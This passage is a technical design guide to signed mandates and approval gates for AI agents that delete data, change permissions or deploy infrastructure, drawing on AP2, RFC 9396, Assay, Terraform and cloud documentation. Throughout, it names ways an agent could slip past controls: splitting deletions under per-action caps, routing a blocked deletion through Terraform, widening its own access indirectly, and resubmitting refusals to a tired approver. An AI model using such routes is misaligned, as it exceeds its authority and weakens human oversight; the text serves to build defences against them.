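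Hidden fields create another risk. AP2 uses a signed format that lets the agent reveal some parts of a mandate and hide others. If a user has approved five shops, the agent can reveal only the one where it is buying. Hiding a permitted shop is harmless because it reduces what the agent can prove it is allowed to do, but hiding a maximum would make the agent appear to have more authority than the user gave it. Under AP2, anyone who defines a constraint must give it a unique type name and state how it is evaluated and which of its fields the agent may hide. The storage team should make its maximum permanently visible.

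### Refusing a bad request before anyone approves it

OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one application limited access to another, has a type field with a similar purpose. Its older permissions are broad labels, such as read access to a profile. The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds structured requests that can describe a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant. The `type` of each request determines which fields it may contain.

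When an application asks for permission, the server that grants access must refuse the request if its type is unknown, if it contains an unknown field or an invalid value, or if a required field is missing. In AP2, the verifier evaluates constraints when the agent is ready to act, so a person could approve an open mandate with a misspelt constraint and learn of the error hours later. A platform can combine the two approaches by checking a mandate's structure before showing it to the approver, and its values when the agent acts.

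RFC 9396 also explains why a platform shouldn't decide by itself whether a new request covers less than an earlier one. Permission to write may include permission to read in one system but not in another. The RFC has no standard method for comparing two requests, because the answer depends on their type. A platform that wants to reuse an earlier approval for a smaller request therefore needs comparison code from the domain owner.

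Approving a request that contains lists can grant more than it appears to. Under RFC 9396, the values in the common fields apply in every combination, so an application that lists "read" and "write" together with "contacts" and "photos" asks for all four combinations. If a storage mandate used the same rule, one entry with the actions "list" and "delete" and two buckets would allow deletion in both. To allow deletion in only one, the team would need two entries.

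RFC 9396 provides no machine-readable description of its types, so developers have to agree on them by other means. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a June draft, proposes a way for applications to look up this information. A company with many domain owners would need a similar catalogue, or agents would have to guess which fields a deletion mandate requires.

### When the envelope assumes a purchase

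A specification that appears to suit every tool can still contain assumptions from one domain. Assay's *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* (2026) is a draft format for signed proof that a user authorised an agent's tool calls. Most of its envelope is general, including the fields for the person, permitted tools, validity period and maximum number of uses. The envelope also ranks operations as read, write or commit, where commit covers financial transactions and irreversible actions.

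For a commit operation, the mandate can include a hash of the exact transaction, so that the agent can't use the mandate for a different one. The hash is optional, but if a team includes it, the transaction must contain a merchant, a list of items and a total amount. Removing the `deployer` role involves none of these. The identity team could omit the hash, but then the mandate would have no hash tying it to that role. The team could also describe the removal as an order for one `deployer` at a price of $0, but every other program that read the record would have to be written to treat that order as a role removal.

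Assay's sample configuration has a similar gap. It treats tools as commit operations if their names begin with words such as "purchase" or "transfer", and it classes file deletion as a write operation, even though a deletion may be irreversible. The name `delete_bucket` matches neither the commit list nor the write list, so under Assay's procedure any valid mandate that covers the tool would be enough. Administrators can change the lists, and would need to if their company used Assay for infrastructure.

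### Rules about when to ask

Raghav and colleagues instead put the rules for each industry in a versioned policy pack, and a common engine evaluates the rules from every pack. Each rule allows an action, denies it or requires approval. A company can add a pack without changing the engine, and several packs can apply to one request. For example, a payment for medical treatment might fall under both health care and finance rules.

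In one example, an agent monitors the transfer of liquefied natural gas. It may stop a transfer immediately if a validated sensor reports a leak, but only a control-room supervisor can approve a restart. The engine needs no built-in knowledge of gas leaks because it just checks whether a field called `context.gasLeakDetected` is true. Other software has to supply that value, and the engine's decisions can be wrong if the value is.

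A pack can determine that deleting a production database needs an administrator's approval, and a mandate records that an administrator gave that approval, which database it covers and its limits. The storage team could provide a rule that sends bucket deletions to an approver, a mandate type for recording the approval, and an evaluator for checking its limits. The platform could then use all three without storage-specific code.

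### When one approval can cover many actions

Asking a person to approve every action takes a lot of their time if an agent repeats the same task hundreds of times. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, which lets a user approve a bounded group of tool calls. ConLeash describes each call by the data it reads, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and what effects the call has. A plain "always allow" for a search tool would cover every search. With ConLeash, a user who allows file searches within `/project/sales/` is not prompted for later searches there, but is prompted again for a search of `/home/`.

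ConLeash sits in front of tools that use the Model Context Protocol. Li and colleagues note that the protocol has no way to limit consent to particular arguments or to revoke it, so the application has to provide both. In their benchmark of 984 traces, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without asking and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the user's permission. In 50 real sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls, a miss rate of about 4%. That rate may be tolerable for file searches, but for deletions a company would want exact limits that the domain owner has defined, rather than general categories.

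An open mandate suits repeated work if its constraints cover everything a reviewer would check each time. Deleting nightly test copies could qualify, since a program can check the bucket, file names and file count. Retiring `reports-staging` qualifies only if the storage team has written a constraint about recent readers. Otherwise, a person needs to check whether anything still uses the bucket.

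A $10 review that covers 200 deletions costs five cents per deletion. But if the approver makes a mistake, the agent may repeat it 200 times, so the mandate should limit the total damage as well as the size of each action.

### Counting uses and running totals

The limit of 50,000 objects is ambiguous if the agent is allowed to use the mandate more than once. Suppose a similar mandate covers another bucket, `logs-staging`, which holds 120,000 old log files, and the agent submits two deletions of 40,000 objects each.

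| Request | Objects | Cap of 50,000 per action | Running total | Total cap of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First deletion | 40,000 | Pass | 40,000 | Pass |
| Second deletion | 40,000 | Pass | 80,000 | Fail |

Each request is within the per-action cap, but together they delete 80,000 objects. An agent can always get around such a cap by splitting the work, and it may do so without bad intent if its tool deletes files in batches. In AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the "Amount Range" constraint limits a single payment, and "Budget" limits the total when another constraint, "Agent Recurrence", allows the agent to reuse the mandate.

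To enforce a cap on total use, the platform has to record earlier uses, because the signed mandate is identical each time and doesn't show how much has been used. The platform can keep this total without interpreting the units. If the storage team's evaluator reports that a request would use 40,000 units, the platform refuses the request if it would push the mandate's total over the cap, and otherwise adds the units to the total.

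Two requests that arrive together can both pass the limit check if each is checked against a total of zero, allowing the agent to delete 80,000 objects. Assay's *Mandate/Intent Evidence* (2026), which explains the reasoning behind the specification, notes that logs alone can't prevent this. The specification instead uses a database transaction that locks the record, checks the limit and raises the count before any other request can read it. If the agent retries a call with the same identifier, the database returns the earlier result and doesn't count the call again.

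Assay counts a use of the mandate before the tool runs. If the system crashes in between, the record shows a use that never took effect. Counting afterward would be worse, because a crash after the deletion could leave a single-use mandate available for a second deletion. With a running total of deleted objects, counting first could leave the agent with only 10,000 objects of its allowance after a failed deletion of 40,000. Someone would then have to correct the count or issue a new mandate. Assay limits the number of uses and the monetary value of a transaction, so a company would have to add its own counter for objects.

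Approved actions that have not yet run should count toward the limit too. Dakota, whose software lets agents schedule payments, includes payments that have not yet gone out in the running total. Without this rule, an agent allowed to delete 50,000 objects could schedule five deletions of 40,000 for the same night, because each is within the limit by itself. Dakota also sets separate limits for each payee and for the agent as a whole, and warns that a program that reads only the payee limit could exceed the agent's overall limit. The storage equivalent would be one limit per bucket and another for everything the agent deletes.

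A company with several gates needs a shared count of how much of the allowance the agent has used. If each gate keeps its own count, the agent can use the full allowance at each one. For high-risk mandates, Wang recommends that a gate reserve the mandate before the action and record its use afterwards. The reservation can expire, so a gate that crashes doesn't block the mandate permanently.

AP2 gives part of this job to the agent. After a successful purchase, the agent is supposed to reduce what it can still do under the open mandate, and it must not present the mandate again unless the verifier rejected the last attempt. But AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker, which could ignore these rules, so the verifier or a system behind it has to keep the count.

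A product can support AP2 without doing this. FARIGATE, an approval gate that accepts AP2 mandates, writes budget and recurrence constraints into its evidence records, but its documentation says it doesn't yet enforce them across several uses. To enforce a total cap, a company using FARIGATE would need another system to keep the running total.

### Expiry and revocation

An expiry time ends a mandate even if nobody remembers to revoke it. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task. For the staging case, that might be an hour, since a mandate that lasts a month could authorise the agent to delete data that somebody puts in the bucket next week.

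Revocation lets an approver withdraw a mandate before it expires. AP2's authorisation model defines no procedure for it. Under Assay, a mandate stops working at the exact time of revocation. Expiry times have a default tolerance of 30 seconds because the clocks on different computers may disagree, but revocation has no tolerance.

Revoking a mandate blocks later actions but does not undo earlier ones. If the agent deletes 40,000 log files at 10:05 and the approver revokes the mandate at 10:30, the first deletion remains authorised and the files remain deleted, but any further deletion under that mandate fails. The platform must therefore check for revocation immediately before each action, since a check at the time of approval would miss a later revocation.

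The gate also needs current revocation records. It can verify Assay's signatures offline using only trusted keys, but it can't check offline whether somebody revoked a mandate a minute ago. A short expiry time limits how long the gate can act on outdated information. The gate should block an irreversible deletion if it can't reach the revocation records.

The published designs differ on whether revoking an agent's mandate also revokes the authority that agent has passed to others. Under Assay, revoking a mandate does not revoke the mandates derived from it. By default, Wang's design revokes them too, and forbids an agent to pass on authority unless its mandate permits it. Wang's defaults are safer for destructive actions, because an approver who revokes a deletion mandate probably doesn't know that a second agent holds a copy of the permission.

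### Are there mandate types for anything except payments?

AP2 defines two mandate types, one for the contents of a purchase and one for the payment, and anyone can define more. In August 2026, its documentation listed only these two. Nobody appears to have published a type for deletions, permission changes or deployments, though companies may have private ones.

Wang's draft from May 2026 comes closest to a published alternative. It covers any action by an agent and requires mandates to name actions with identifiers that can't be confused across organisations. But by design it leaves the list of actions to others, and its worked example is a purchase. It is also an Internet-Draft, a work in progress that expires on 19 November 2026 unless renewed or replaced.

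AP2's own development is likely to stay focused on payments. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes authentication standards, and dates the announcement to 28 April. The alliance's payments group is using AP2 as a basis for specifications, while a separate group works on how agents authenticate.

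Few organisations seem to be using even the payment types seriously. Lumar's *AP2* (2026), a July assessment by a company that studies how ready websites are for agents, places the protocol in "early pilots" and says nobody has independently measured the results. A company that wants AP2-style mandates for its infrastructure can follow the published structure and order of checks, but would have to write the mandate types, evaluators and shared counter itself.

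## What should a mandate for deletion, permissions or deployment contain?

A company that wants mandates for deletion, permissions or deployment has to design its own mandate types. The three designs here are examples, not standards. They cover only each mandate's contents, because the common envelope already holds the signer, the agent's key and the expiry time.

A sample request in UT Austin's slides, for publishing a makeup quiz, is a useful pattern. It specifies the quiz, the student, the opening and closing times, and a hash of the questions. Its two preconditions are that nobody has attempted the quiz and that it is still unpublished. If either stops being true before the quiz goes out, the approval is stale, meaning it no longer covers the action.

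Mandates for deletion, permissions and deployment each need their own fields and preconditions. The numbers in the table are examples. A saved plan is a file that lists the exact changes an infrastructure tool will make.

| | Deletion | Permissions | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | Exact resources and versions, object count, dependants, retention and legal holds, tested backup | Who gains or loses which role on what, resulting access, duration, reason | Hash of the saved plan, counts of created, changed and destroyed resources, environment, time window, cost ceiling, rollback |
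| Constraints | At most 50,000 objects; no reader in the past 90 days; no legal holds | The agent's own access must not grow; every grant must expire | At most three resources destroyed; staging account only; estimated cost under the ceiling |
| Facts to fetch before asking | Access logs, holds, undo period, last restore test | Current holders, the role's permissions, recent use | The plan's contents, the account, a price estimate |
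| What makes approval stale | An object changes or arrives, a new reader appears, or somebody adds a hold | The role's permissions or holders change | The plan file or the recorded state changes |
| How to undo the action | Restore the deleted data or use the backup | Withdraw the grant, or rebuild the role from a saved copy | Apply the earlier configuration and restore any data separately |

### Deleting data

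Before the request to delete `reports-staging` reaches an approver, the storage team's software could prepare a closed mandate with these contents:

```json
{
  "vct": "com.example.storage.delete.1",
  "bucket": "reports-staging",
  "inventory_sha256": "(hash of the list of objects and versions)",
  "object_count": 41200,
  "dependants": [
    { "name": "monthly-revenue", "environment": "production",
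      "last_read": "2026-10-01" }
  ],
  "legal_holds": 0,
  "soft_delete_days": 7,
  "backup_restored_on": "2026-09-20"
}
```

The software fills in `dependants` by searching the storage service's access logs for programs that have read the bucket in the past 90 days. The agent had no reason to run this search, because the operations team believed nobody used the environment. The search finds a production report that read the bucket on 1 October. If the agent is relying on an open mandate with the 90-day constraint, the deletion fails. If it is asking for direct approval, the approver sees the report's name in the request and can contact its owner before deciding.

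The search results depend on how far back the search goes. On 7 October, a search of the past five days would find nothing, and even a 90-day search would miss a tax report that runs every January. If access logging was off, the software should record the dependants as unknown, because an empty list would suggest that a search had been run and found no readers.

The object count can mislead too, since an engineer could replace one file with another and leave the count at 41,200. The mandate therefore includes a hash of the inventory, which lists every object and its version. Amazon S3, AWS's storage service, can also check each object just before deleting it. AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports conditional deletes in S3 general purpose buckets* (2025) describes requests that include an ETag, an identifier that changes when the object's contents change. S3 deletes the object only if the ETag still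 matches.

According to AWS's *How to perform conditional deletes*, a program can send an asterisk instead of an ETag, but S3 then checks only that the object exists, so the agent could delete a file that somebody had rewritten since the approval. AWS's *Enforce conditional deletes on Amazon S3 buckets* shows how a bucket's owner can set a policy that blocks any deletion request without a condition, so the storage team can require one without relying on the platform.

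Conditional deletion protects the objects on the list but doesn't detect new ones. As Grigorev notes, an S3 bucket has to be empty before anyone can delete it, so the agent should delete only the 41,200 listed objects and then try to delete the bucket. If an engineer has added a file in the meantime, the bucket deletion fails and the file survives. A tool that empties the bucket first would remove this protection.

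A legal hold preserves a record that a company may need for a lawsuit or an investigation. According to AWS, a hold in S3 has no expiry date and applies to one version of one object. AWS also says that a hold does not stop somebody from adding a delete marker, which makes S3 behave in most ways as though the object were gone. The held version would survive, but a report that reads the file in the usual way could fail. The mandate therefore needs to list both the legal holds and anything that depends on the file.

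### Making a deletion reversible

The approver needs to know whether the storage team can undo the deletion, and for how long. Many storage services offer soft deletion, which hides deleted data for a set period before erasing it. Google Cloud's *Soft delete* gives a default period of 7 days for buckets that support the feature. Customers can choose any period from 7 to 90 days or turn the feature off.

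Seven days would not be enough for `reports-staging`. If the agent deleted the bucket on 7 October, the monthly report would next run on 1 November, so the storage team would need a period of at least 25 days, plus time to notice the failure and start a restore.

A staging bucket may have no undo period, because Google Cloud recommends keeping temporary data, such as "staging files", in buckets without soft deletion to reduce costs. That advice is sensible if a program can recreate the files, but the data in `reports-staging` became important when a production report began to use it. The mandate should therefore show the bucket's current soft-deletion setting, which may differ from the default.

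The storage team has to change the setting before the deletion, because a new period does not apply to data already soft-deleted. Google Cloud also warns that a change can need up to 30 seconds to take effect, so an agent that turned on soft deletion and immediately deleted the objects could still lose them permanently.

To restore the bucket, according to Google Cloud's *Use soft-deleted buckets*, a person needs its generation number, which distinguishes it from other buckets that have had the same name. They must first delete any new bucket called `reports-staging`. The command-line tool and the programming interface restore the bucket without its objects, which require a separate operation. A bulk restore may take an hour or more to begin, and tags may not come back. The storage team should save the generation number and tags before the deletion and tell the approver how long recovery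 would take.

Soft deletion also fails if somebody deletes the whole cloud project. Google Cloud recommends restricting project deletion or keeping backups of critical data in a different project. A mandate that required only a backup in the same project would not protect the data, because the backup would be deleted too.

The `backup_restored_on` field records when the storage team last restored the data successfully. After losing his database, Grigorev automated a daily restore test. At about 3 a.m., a program creates a new database from that night's backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and then counts the rows in one table. This shows that the backup opens and contains data, but not that every table is complete. For a bucket, the storage team could restore the backup to a temporary location and compare the restored copy's inventory with the original's.

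### Changing permissions

A permissions mandate should identify which person or program gains or loses which role, on which resource, for how long and why. It should also state their effective access, meaning everything they could do after the change through all of their roles and groups.

Effective access matters because a small edit to a role applies to every holder of that role. Suppose `deployer` is held by five staging pipelines and one pipeline that releases software to production. If the agent adds permission to read every bucket in a project with 30 buckets, that one-line change creates up to 180 new combinations of holder and bucket. The effect of removing the role is just as easy to underestimate, since the production pipeline would stop working along with the staging ones.

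Some permissions let their holders obtain others. If the agent gives `deployer` permission to edit roles, any of its six holders could give itself administrator rights. A mandate that recorded only "one permission added to `deployer`" would not distinguish this change from a harmless one.

A role's name can also hide how much access it grants. Google Cloud tells users to request the Storage Admin role on the project to restore a soft-deleted bucket, although it lists only four permissions as required for the task. An agent that followed these instructions would request administrator access across the project to restore one bucket. The approver would probably notice the problem if the mandate showed that the agent could also delete every other bucket. The identity team could then offer a role with just the four permissions.

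The ban on self-grants has to cover indirect routes. Comparing the agent's name with the recipient's name would catch an agent that assigned itself a new role, but would miss one that added permissions to a role it already held, joined a group, or gave access to another program whose credentials it could use. The identity team's evaluator should calculate the agent's effective access before and after the change, and reject the request if that access would grow. The evaluator also needs a list of the accounts the agent can act through, so that it counts access gained through another program.

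The second constraint requires every grant to have its own expiry, separate from the mandate's. AP2's sample open mandate lasts one hour, which limits when the agent may act. With a permissions mandate of the same length, the agent could grant access in the 59th minute, and the recipient would keep it indefinitely unless the grant also had an end time. The identity service should enforce that end time, because the agent may have stopped running by then.

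Time-limited access is already common for human administrators. Microsoft's Entra Privileged Identity Management and Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager let eligible people request a powerful role for a limited period and give a reason. GitHub, a software development platform, has a related safeguard for automated jobs. According to its *Deployments and environments*, a job can't read the secrets stored for a protected environment until a reviewer approves the job. If a production password is stored only there, an unapproved job can't use it.

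GitHub adds that jobs on a customer's own machines do not run in an isolated container, even if they use protected environments. A company that runs jobs this way has to make sure that no job leaves a password where the next one can read it.

An expiry time does not suit the removal of `deployer`, because the operations team wants the role removed permanently. The identity team could instead suspend the role for five weeks and delete it only if nothing fails. Every weekly and monthly job would run at least once in that time, and an administrator could reverse the suspension in seconds.

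To rebuild the deleted role, the identity team needs a saved copy of its permissions, its holders and the resources it covered. Even this may not restore everything, because some services treat a recreated role as a new identity even if it has the same name, and other systems may reject it until someone updates their settings.

An approval to remove a role becomes stale if the role's holders change. For example, an approver might accept the removal because only staging pipelines use the role, and an engineer might then give it to a production pipeline. The mandate should include a hash of the list of holders so that the platform can detect such a change.

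### Deploying infrastructure

HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, recommends a human review between planning and execution. Its *Running Terraform in automation* describes the usual order as preparing the working directory, saving a plan, having a person review it, and applying the saved file. According to HashiCorp's introduction to Terraform, applying a saved plan makes only the changes listed in it.

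Without a saved plan, the approver can agree to one set of changes and get another. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that if nobody supplies a plan file, Terraform calculates a new plan when the command runs. For example, an approver reads "retire staging: one change, three deletions" at 10:00, an engineer edits the configuration at 10:10, and the approver approves the request at 10:20. When the command runs, the new plan deletes the production database instead of the staging one. It still contains one change and three deletions, so it matches the description, but its hash would differ from the original plan's.

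Grigorev's `terraform destroy` went wrong in a similar way, because the agent had swapped the state file, which changed what the same command would delete. A saved plan made after the swap would have shown the difference.

HashiCorp says that Terraform applies a saved plan file without a confirmation prompt, even when the plan includes deletions, because supplying the file counts as approval. The platform therefore has to check the mandate before it passes the file to Terraform.

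The mandate should contain the plan file's hash, not the file itself. According to HashiCorp, a plan file holds a full copy of the configuration, the recorded state and the variables, any of which may include passwords. The platform can keep the file in protected storage and recalculate the hash before using the file.

### Counting what a plan destroys

The infrastructure team should calculate the counts from the plan, since the agent's summary may be wrong. Terraform can convert a saved plan to JSON, a text format that programs can read. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* shows that each entry includes the resource's type, its address, and actions such as "create", "update" or "delete".

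If the cloud provider can't change a resource in place, Terraform replaces it, and the JSON lists a deletion and a creation for the same resource. This may not matter for a web server with no data of its own, but a replacement database could be empty. HashiCorp suggests scanning the actions for "delete", which also catches replacements. If the one change in the staging plan is a replacement, the plan destroys four resources and exceeds a limit of three.

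The plan may also be missing some information. Terraform marks values that will be available only once it applies the plan, such as the identifier of a server that doesn't exist yet. It also marks a plan as incomplete if the deployment will probably need another round of planning and applying. The platform should treat that second round as a new deployment with its own mandate, because the approver has not seen what it will do.

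The `environment` field should include the cloud account's number as well as the word "staging". Teams sometimes run Terraform's plan step with read-only credentials and its apply step with more powerful ones. HashiCorp warns that Terraform can't detect whether both sets of credentials give access to the same resources. The platform should therefore check that both sets belong to the account in the mandate.

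Terraform's JSON format has no field for prices, so the infrastructure team has to estimate the cost separately to apply a cost ceiling. The team also has to state the period the estimate covers, because a server that costs $0.50 an hour costs $360 over 30 days. Charges for network traffic or storage may depend on later use, so the ceiling can limit the estimate but not the final bill.

Terraform can detect some stale plans. According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, each state snapshot has a serial number, which increases with every new snapshot, and an identifier for the series it belongs to. A saved plan contains both values from the snapshot it was based on, and Terraform compares them with those of the latest snapshot when somebody applies the plan.

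This comparison would miss a change made by hand in the cloud provider's console, because no new snapshot would record it. It would also miss new files in a bucket, since Terraform normally manages the bucket but not all the files other programs put in it. A short time window reduces the chance of such changes, and the deletion mandate's inventory covers the files.

Waiting for approval creates extra work if several plans are outstanding. When Terraform applies one, any other plan based on the same state becomes invalid and someone has to regenerate it. HashiCorp therefore recommends allowing only one outstanding plan at a time. On a busy team, a slow approver could hold up everyone else's deployments, which is a good reason to keep plans small and give each environment its own state.

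### What GitHub's deployment rules cover

GitHub's deployment protection rules control whether a job may run against an environment. An administrator can restrict an environment to certain branches, which are separate lines of development, and require one of up to six listed people or teams to approve each job. A wait timer can delay the job by one minute to 30 days. The timer starts when the job is triggered, so it can't confine deployments to working hours, and the time window in the mandate needs a separate check.

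GitHub's required reviewers approve a job, which may run any commands in its workflow. If the job runs `terraform apply` without a saved plan, the reviewer has not approved an exact set of changes. A team can fix this with two jobs. The first saves the plan and publishes its hash. The second, which needs approval, checks the hash and applies the saved plan.

GitHub also offers custom rules, which let an outside service approve or block a deployment. A company's platform could use one to hold the second job until the platform has verified the mandate. According to GitHub's documentation, custom rules are in public preview and subject to change. Administrators can bypass an environment's rules by default, so a company that relies on them for production should turn that option off.

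Smaller companies may not have access to GitHub's deployment gates. On the Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers and wait timers work only in public repositories, according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*. A company with private code on one of these plans would need to upgrade or put the gate elsewhere.

### Rolling a deployment back

A rollback normally reapplies the previous configuration, which works well for resources that Terraform can rebuild from their description but does not bring back data. Grigorev rebuilt other parts of his infrastructure relatively quickly with Terraform, but he needed AWS to recover his data.

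The `rollback` field should therefore identify the earlier configuration and list any resource whose data needs a separate restore. If any resources are listed, the deployment also deletes data and should require more than a deployment mandate.

### When one plan needs three mandates

Suppose the three resources the staging plan deletes are a test server, a database called `staging-db` and a role called `db-restore`, which allows its holders to restore that database. The agent submits the plan through one tool, but the plan changes infrastructure, destroys data and changes permissions. The platform should require a deployment mandate for the plan, a deletion mandate for the database and a permissions mandate for the role.

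If a Terraform plan containing a deletion required only the deployment mandate, an agent could use one to avoid the storage team's checks. A direct call to delete `reports-staging` would fail because a production report reads the bucket, but a plan that deleted it would go through. The agent could do this without bad intentions, since trying Terraform after the direct call failed would be an ordinary way to complete the task.

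It is simpler to let each domain owner's evaluator check the part in its domain than to add the storage and identity fields to the deployment mandate. If those fields were added, the infrastructure team would have to maintain checks for legal holds, effective access and database backups, and update them whenever another team changed its rules.

A count of destroyed resources can leave out whether a copy of a deleted database will survive. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* requires the person deleting a database to decide whether to take a final snapshot and whether to keep the automated backups. If they don't keep the automated backups, AWS deletes them with the database, but manual snapshots survive, according to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*.

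A mandate to delete a database should require the name of a final snapshot and a recent restore test. Retained automated backups expire, and no new ones are made after the database is deleted, so AWS's *Retaining automated backups* strongly suggests taking a final snapshot as well. AWS says its support team might be able to recover a database for up to six days after a deletion request, but that possibility should not count as a backup. The storage team can also turn on deletion protection, which blocks the deletion until somebody turns it off.

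AP2 requires both of its mandate types for a single purchase. The merchant checks the mandate for the goods, the company that supplies the payment credential checks the mandate for the payment, and a hash links both to the same checkout. Each mandate for a Terraform plan could likewise include the plan's hash, so that an agent couldn't combine a database approval from Monday's plan with a role approval from Tuesday's.

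The platform has to find out which mandates a plan needs. Each domain owner could register the resource types it is responsible for, and the platform could check every changed resource in the plan's JSON against that register. It should hold any plan that deletes a resource whose type nobody has registered. The infrastructure team should also look for provisioners, which are scripts or commands that Terraform can run while creating or destroying a resource, because a provisioner could delete a bucket without any bucket appearing in the list of changes.

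All the mandates must be in place before Terraform starts. By default, it runs up to ten operations at once, according to HashiCorp, so the platform can't rely on stopping it between removing the role and deleting the database. If one approver refuses, the whole plan has to wait. The agent can prepare a smaller plan without the disputed deletion, but that plan has a new hash and needs new mandates.

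Three mandates do not always require three people, since one approver may be entitled to sign all of them. If they do, the extra reviews should still be worth their cost for serious actions. Under the earlier assumptions of $10 per review, a 0.5% chance of error and a $200,000 loss, two more reviews cost $20 and pay for themselves if together they raise the chance of catching an error by more than two percentage points. They would not pay for themselves for nightly deletion of a disposable test database, so the storage team could issue an open mandate for such databases.

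Separate checks can still miss a problem that arises only when actions are combined. The storage team's evaluator might pass the deletion of `staging-db` because holders of `db-restore` can recover it from a snapshot. The identity team's evaluator might pass the removal of `db-restore` because nobody has used the role for months. After the plan runs, the snapshot still exists, but the people who were supposed to restore it no longer have permission.

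For example, soft deletion in Google Cloud's storage service does not preserve the access rules on managed folders, which group objects so that an administrator can set permissions for them together. If somebody deletes both an object and the folder that granted access to it, they may have to recreate the rules before they can restore the object, according to Google Cloud.

Each evaluator should therefore receive the whole plan and judge its part against the access and resources that will remain afterward. In the staging case, the storage team's evaluator would reject the plan because it removes `db-restore`, the role needed to recover the database. The agent could then propose two plans, one to delete the database and another to remove the role only after the restore period has ended.

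## How does a platform pause an agent and then do exactly what was approved?

To pause an agent, a platform holds the agent's tool call, saves its progress and waits for a person's answer. The wait may last minutes or weeks, and in that time the data can change or a server can crash. The platform therefore needs a procedure that ensures the approved action runs once or not at all.

### From the request to the result

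Suppose the owner of the monthly revenue report has moved it to another bucket, and the operations team still wants to delete `reports-staging`. The agent calls `delete_bucket` again. A complete approval has nine steps:

1. The gate intercepts the call before it reaches the storage service.
2. The platform fixes the arguments by writing down the exact action, including the inventory of 41,200 objects, and calculating a hash of that record.
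3. It saves the run, which consists of the agent's conversation, the pending call and the results of finished calls. The agent's program can then shut down.
4. It notifies the approver and shows them the saved request.
5. It receives the decision and stores it with the request's identifier.
6. It verifies that the decision came from somebody entitled to make it, matches the hash and has not been used before.
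7. It rechecks the conditions, such as whether anybody has added a legal hold.
8. It executes the saved call once.
9. It records the storage service's reply and returns it to the agent, which continues its work.

The sixth step is easy to get wrong. Cloudflare's sample approval page sends the fixed name "admin" whenever anyone clicks "Approve", so a company that copies the code should take the name from the person's login instead.

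*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that covers most of these steps. A separate program, the commit adapter, holds the only credential for the action. Before using it, the adapter checks that the run passed through the required approval step, that the decision fits the company's rules, and that the action's hash matches the approved one. A log entry reading "Alice approved" would not be enough, because it doesn't identify what she approved.

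The evidence comes from reconstructing such records for 271,035 public traces of code review, translation and writing assistance. It shows that such records can be produced, but not that a company using the design would have fewer accidents.

The design also applies the company rules that were in force when a request began. If the company starts requiring two approvers at noon, a deletion requested at 11:00 still needs only one. A cautious company could cancel pending requests whenever it makes the rules stricter.

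### Why a changed argument needs a new decision

Approval to delete `reports-staging` doesn't cover deleting `reports-production`. Comparing hashes shows whether an action has changed since it was approved, but not whether the change is harmless, so the platform should treat every changed action as a new request unless an open mandate already covers it.

If the platform asks the model to write an approved call again, the model may accidentally change an argument, so the platform should run the saved call instead.

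The approver may also want to change the request, for example by keeping 1,200 of the objects. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow this by recording separate hashes of the original request, the edit and the result. The adapter then accepts only the edited version.

### Running the action once

Suppose the platform sends the deletion request, the storage service carries it out, and the connection fails before the reply arrives. The platform can't tell whether the bucket still exists. Repeating the request could delete the wrong bucket, because an engineer may have created a new `reports-staging` in the meantime.

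An idempotency key prevents a retry from repeating the action, if the storage service supports such keys. The platform attaches a unique label to the request and reuses it for any retry. The service recognises the label and returns the earlier result. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the key from the hash of the approval record, so every retry under one approval has the same key. If a service doesn't accept such keys, the platform should check the target before retrying, and ask a person if the result is unclear.

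The platform also has to use each decision only once, since an approver may double-click or a message system may deliver an answer twice. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested how five agent frameworks continue after a pause, mostly using scripted tasks without a language model. In LangGraph 1.2.9, a second answer did nothing if it arrived after the run had finished. But when several processes resumed the same paused run at once, the approved action usually ran once per process. With two processes on separate machines, the action ran twice in all ten trials.

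The remedy, as with running totals, is a shared database that lets only one process claim the approval. Khan tested such a gate in ten trials and recorded exactly one effect in each.

After crashes, LangGraph also re-ran a finished task even though it had saved the result, and CrewAI 1.15.2 repeated completed work, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph's developers had fixed two related faults by version 1.2.9. Khan, an independent researcher, has not yet published the test code, so outsiders can't easily reproduce the results.

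*When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a coding case in which resuming the run repeated an edit that the agent had already finished, whether the reviewer approved or refused the pending action. After an approval, the duplicate edit stopped the project from compiling. Saving the result of each tool call separately avoided the repeat, and the project passed all 390 of its tests.

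### Refusals and missing answers

The platform should return a refusal to the agent as the result of its call, so that the agent can stop or propose something else. It should also record each refusal. Otherwise, the agent could keep resubmitting the same request until a tired approver accepted it.

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, proposes that companies choose in advance what happens when nobody answers a request. The platform can pass the request to the next person, suspend the work, end the session or approve automatically. The draft bans automatic approval for actions that the company has marked as high-value. Deleting `reports-staging` belongs in that group.

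Under the same draft, each approver gets at least 60 seconds and can extend the deadline once. While the request is pending, the agent can read data and plan, but the platform rejects any change to the object under review. It also rejects a decision that arrives after the request has closed, and logs the attempt.

The platform should set separate limits for how long an approver has to decide and how long the decision stays valid. An approver might reasonably take three days to reply, but once they approve, the platform should delete the bucket within minutes, while the facts they relied on are still current. It should also refresh those facts when the approver opens a request that has been waiting for days.

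### Which calls each gate can see

A company can put the approval gate in the client, the agent runtime, a gateway or the system of record. An agent runtime is the framework that runs the model, calls its tools and saves its progress. A gateway is a shared server that routes tool calls from many agents.

| Gate | Calls it can see | Calls it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Calls that this application forwards | Tools on the model provider's machines, and calls from other applications |
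| Agent runtime | Calls made through the framework's tools | Requests hidden inside a script or terminal command |
| Gateway | Calls from every agent that uses the gateway | Direct requests that bypass it |
| System of record | Every request to that system, including those from scripts | Actions in other systems |
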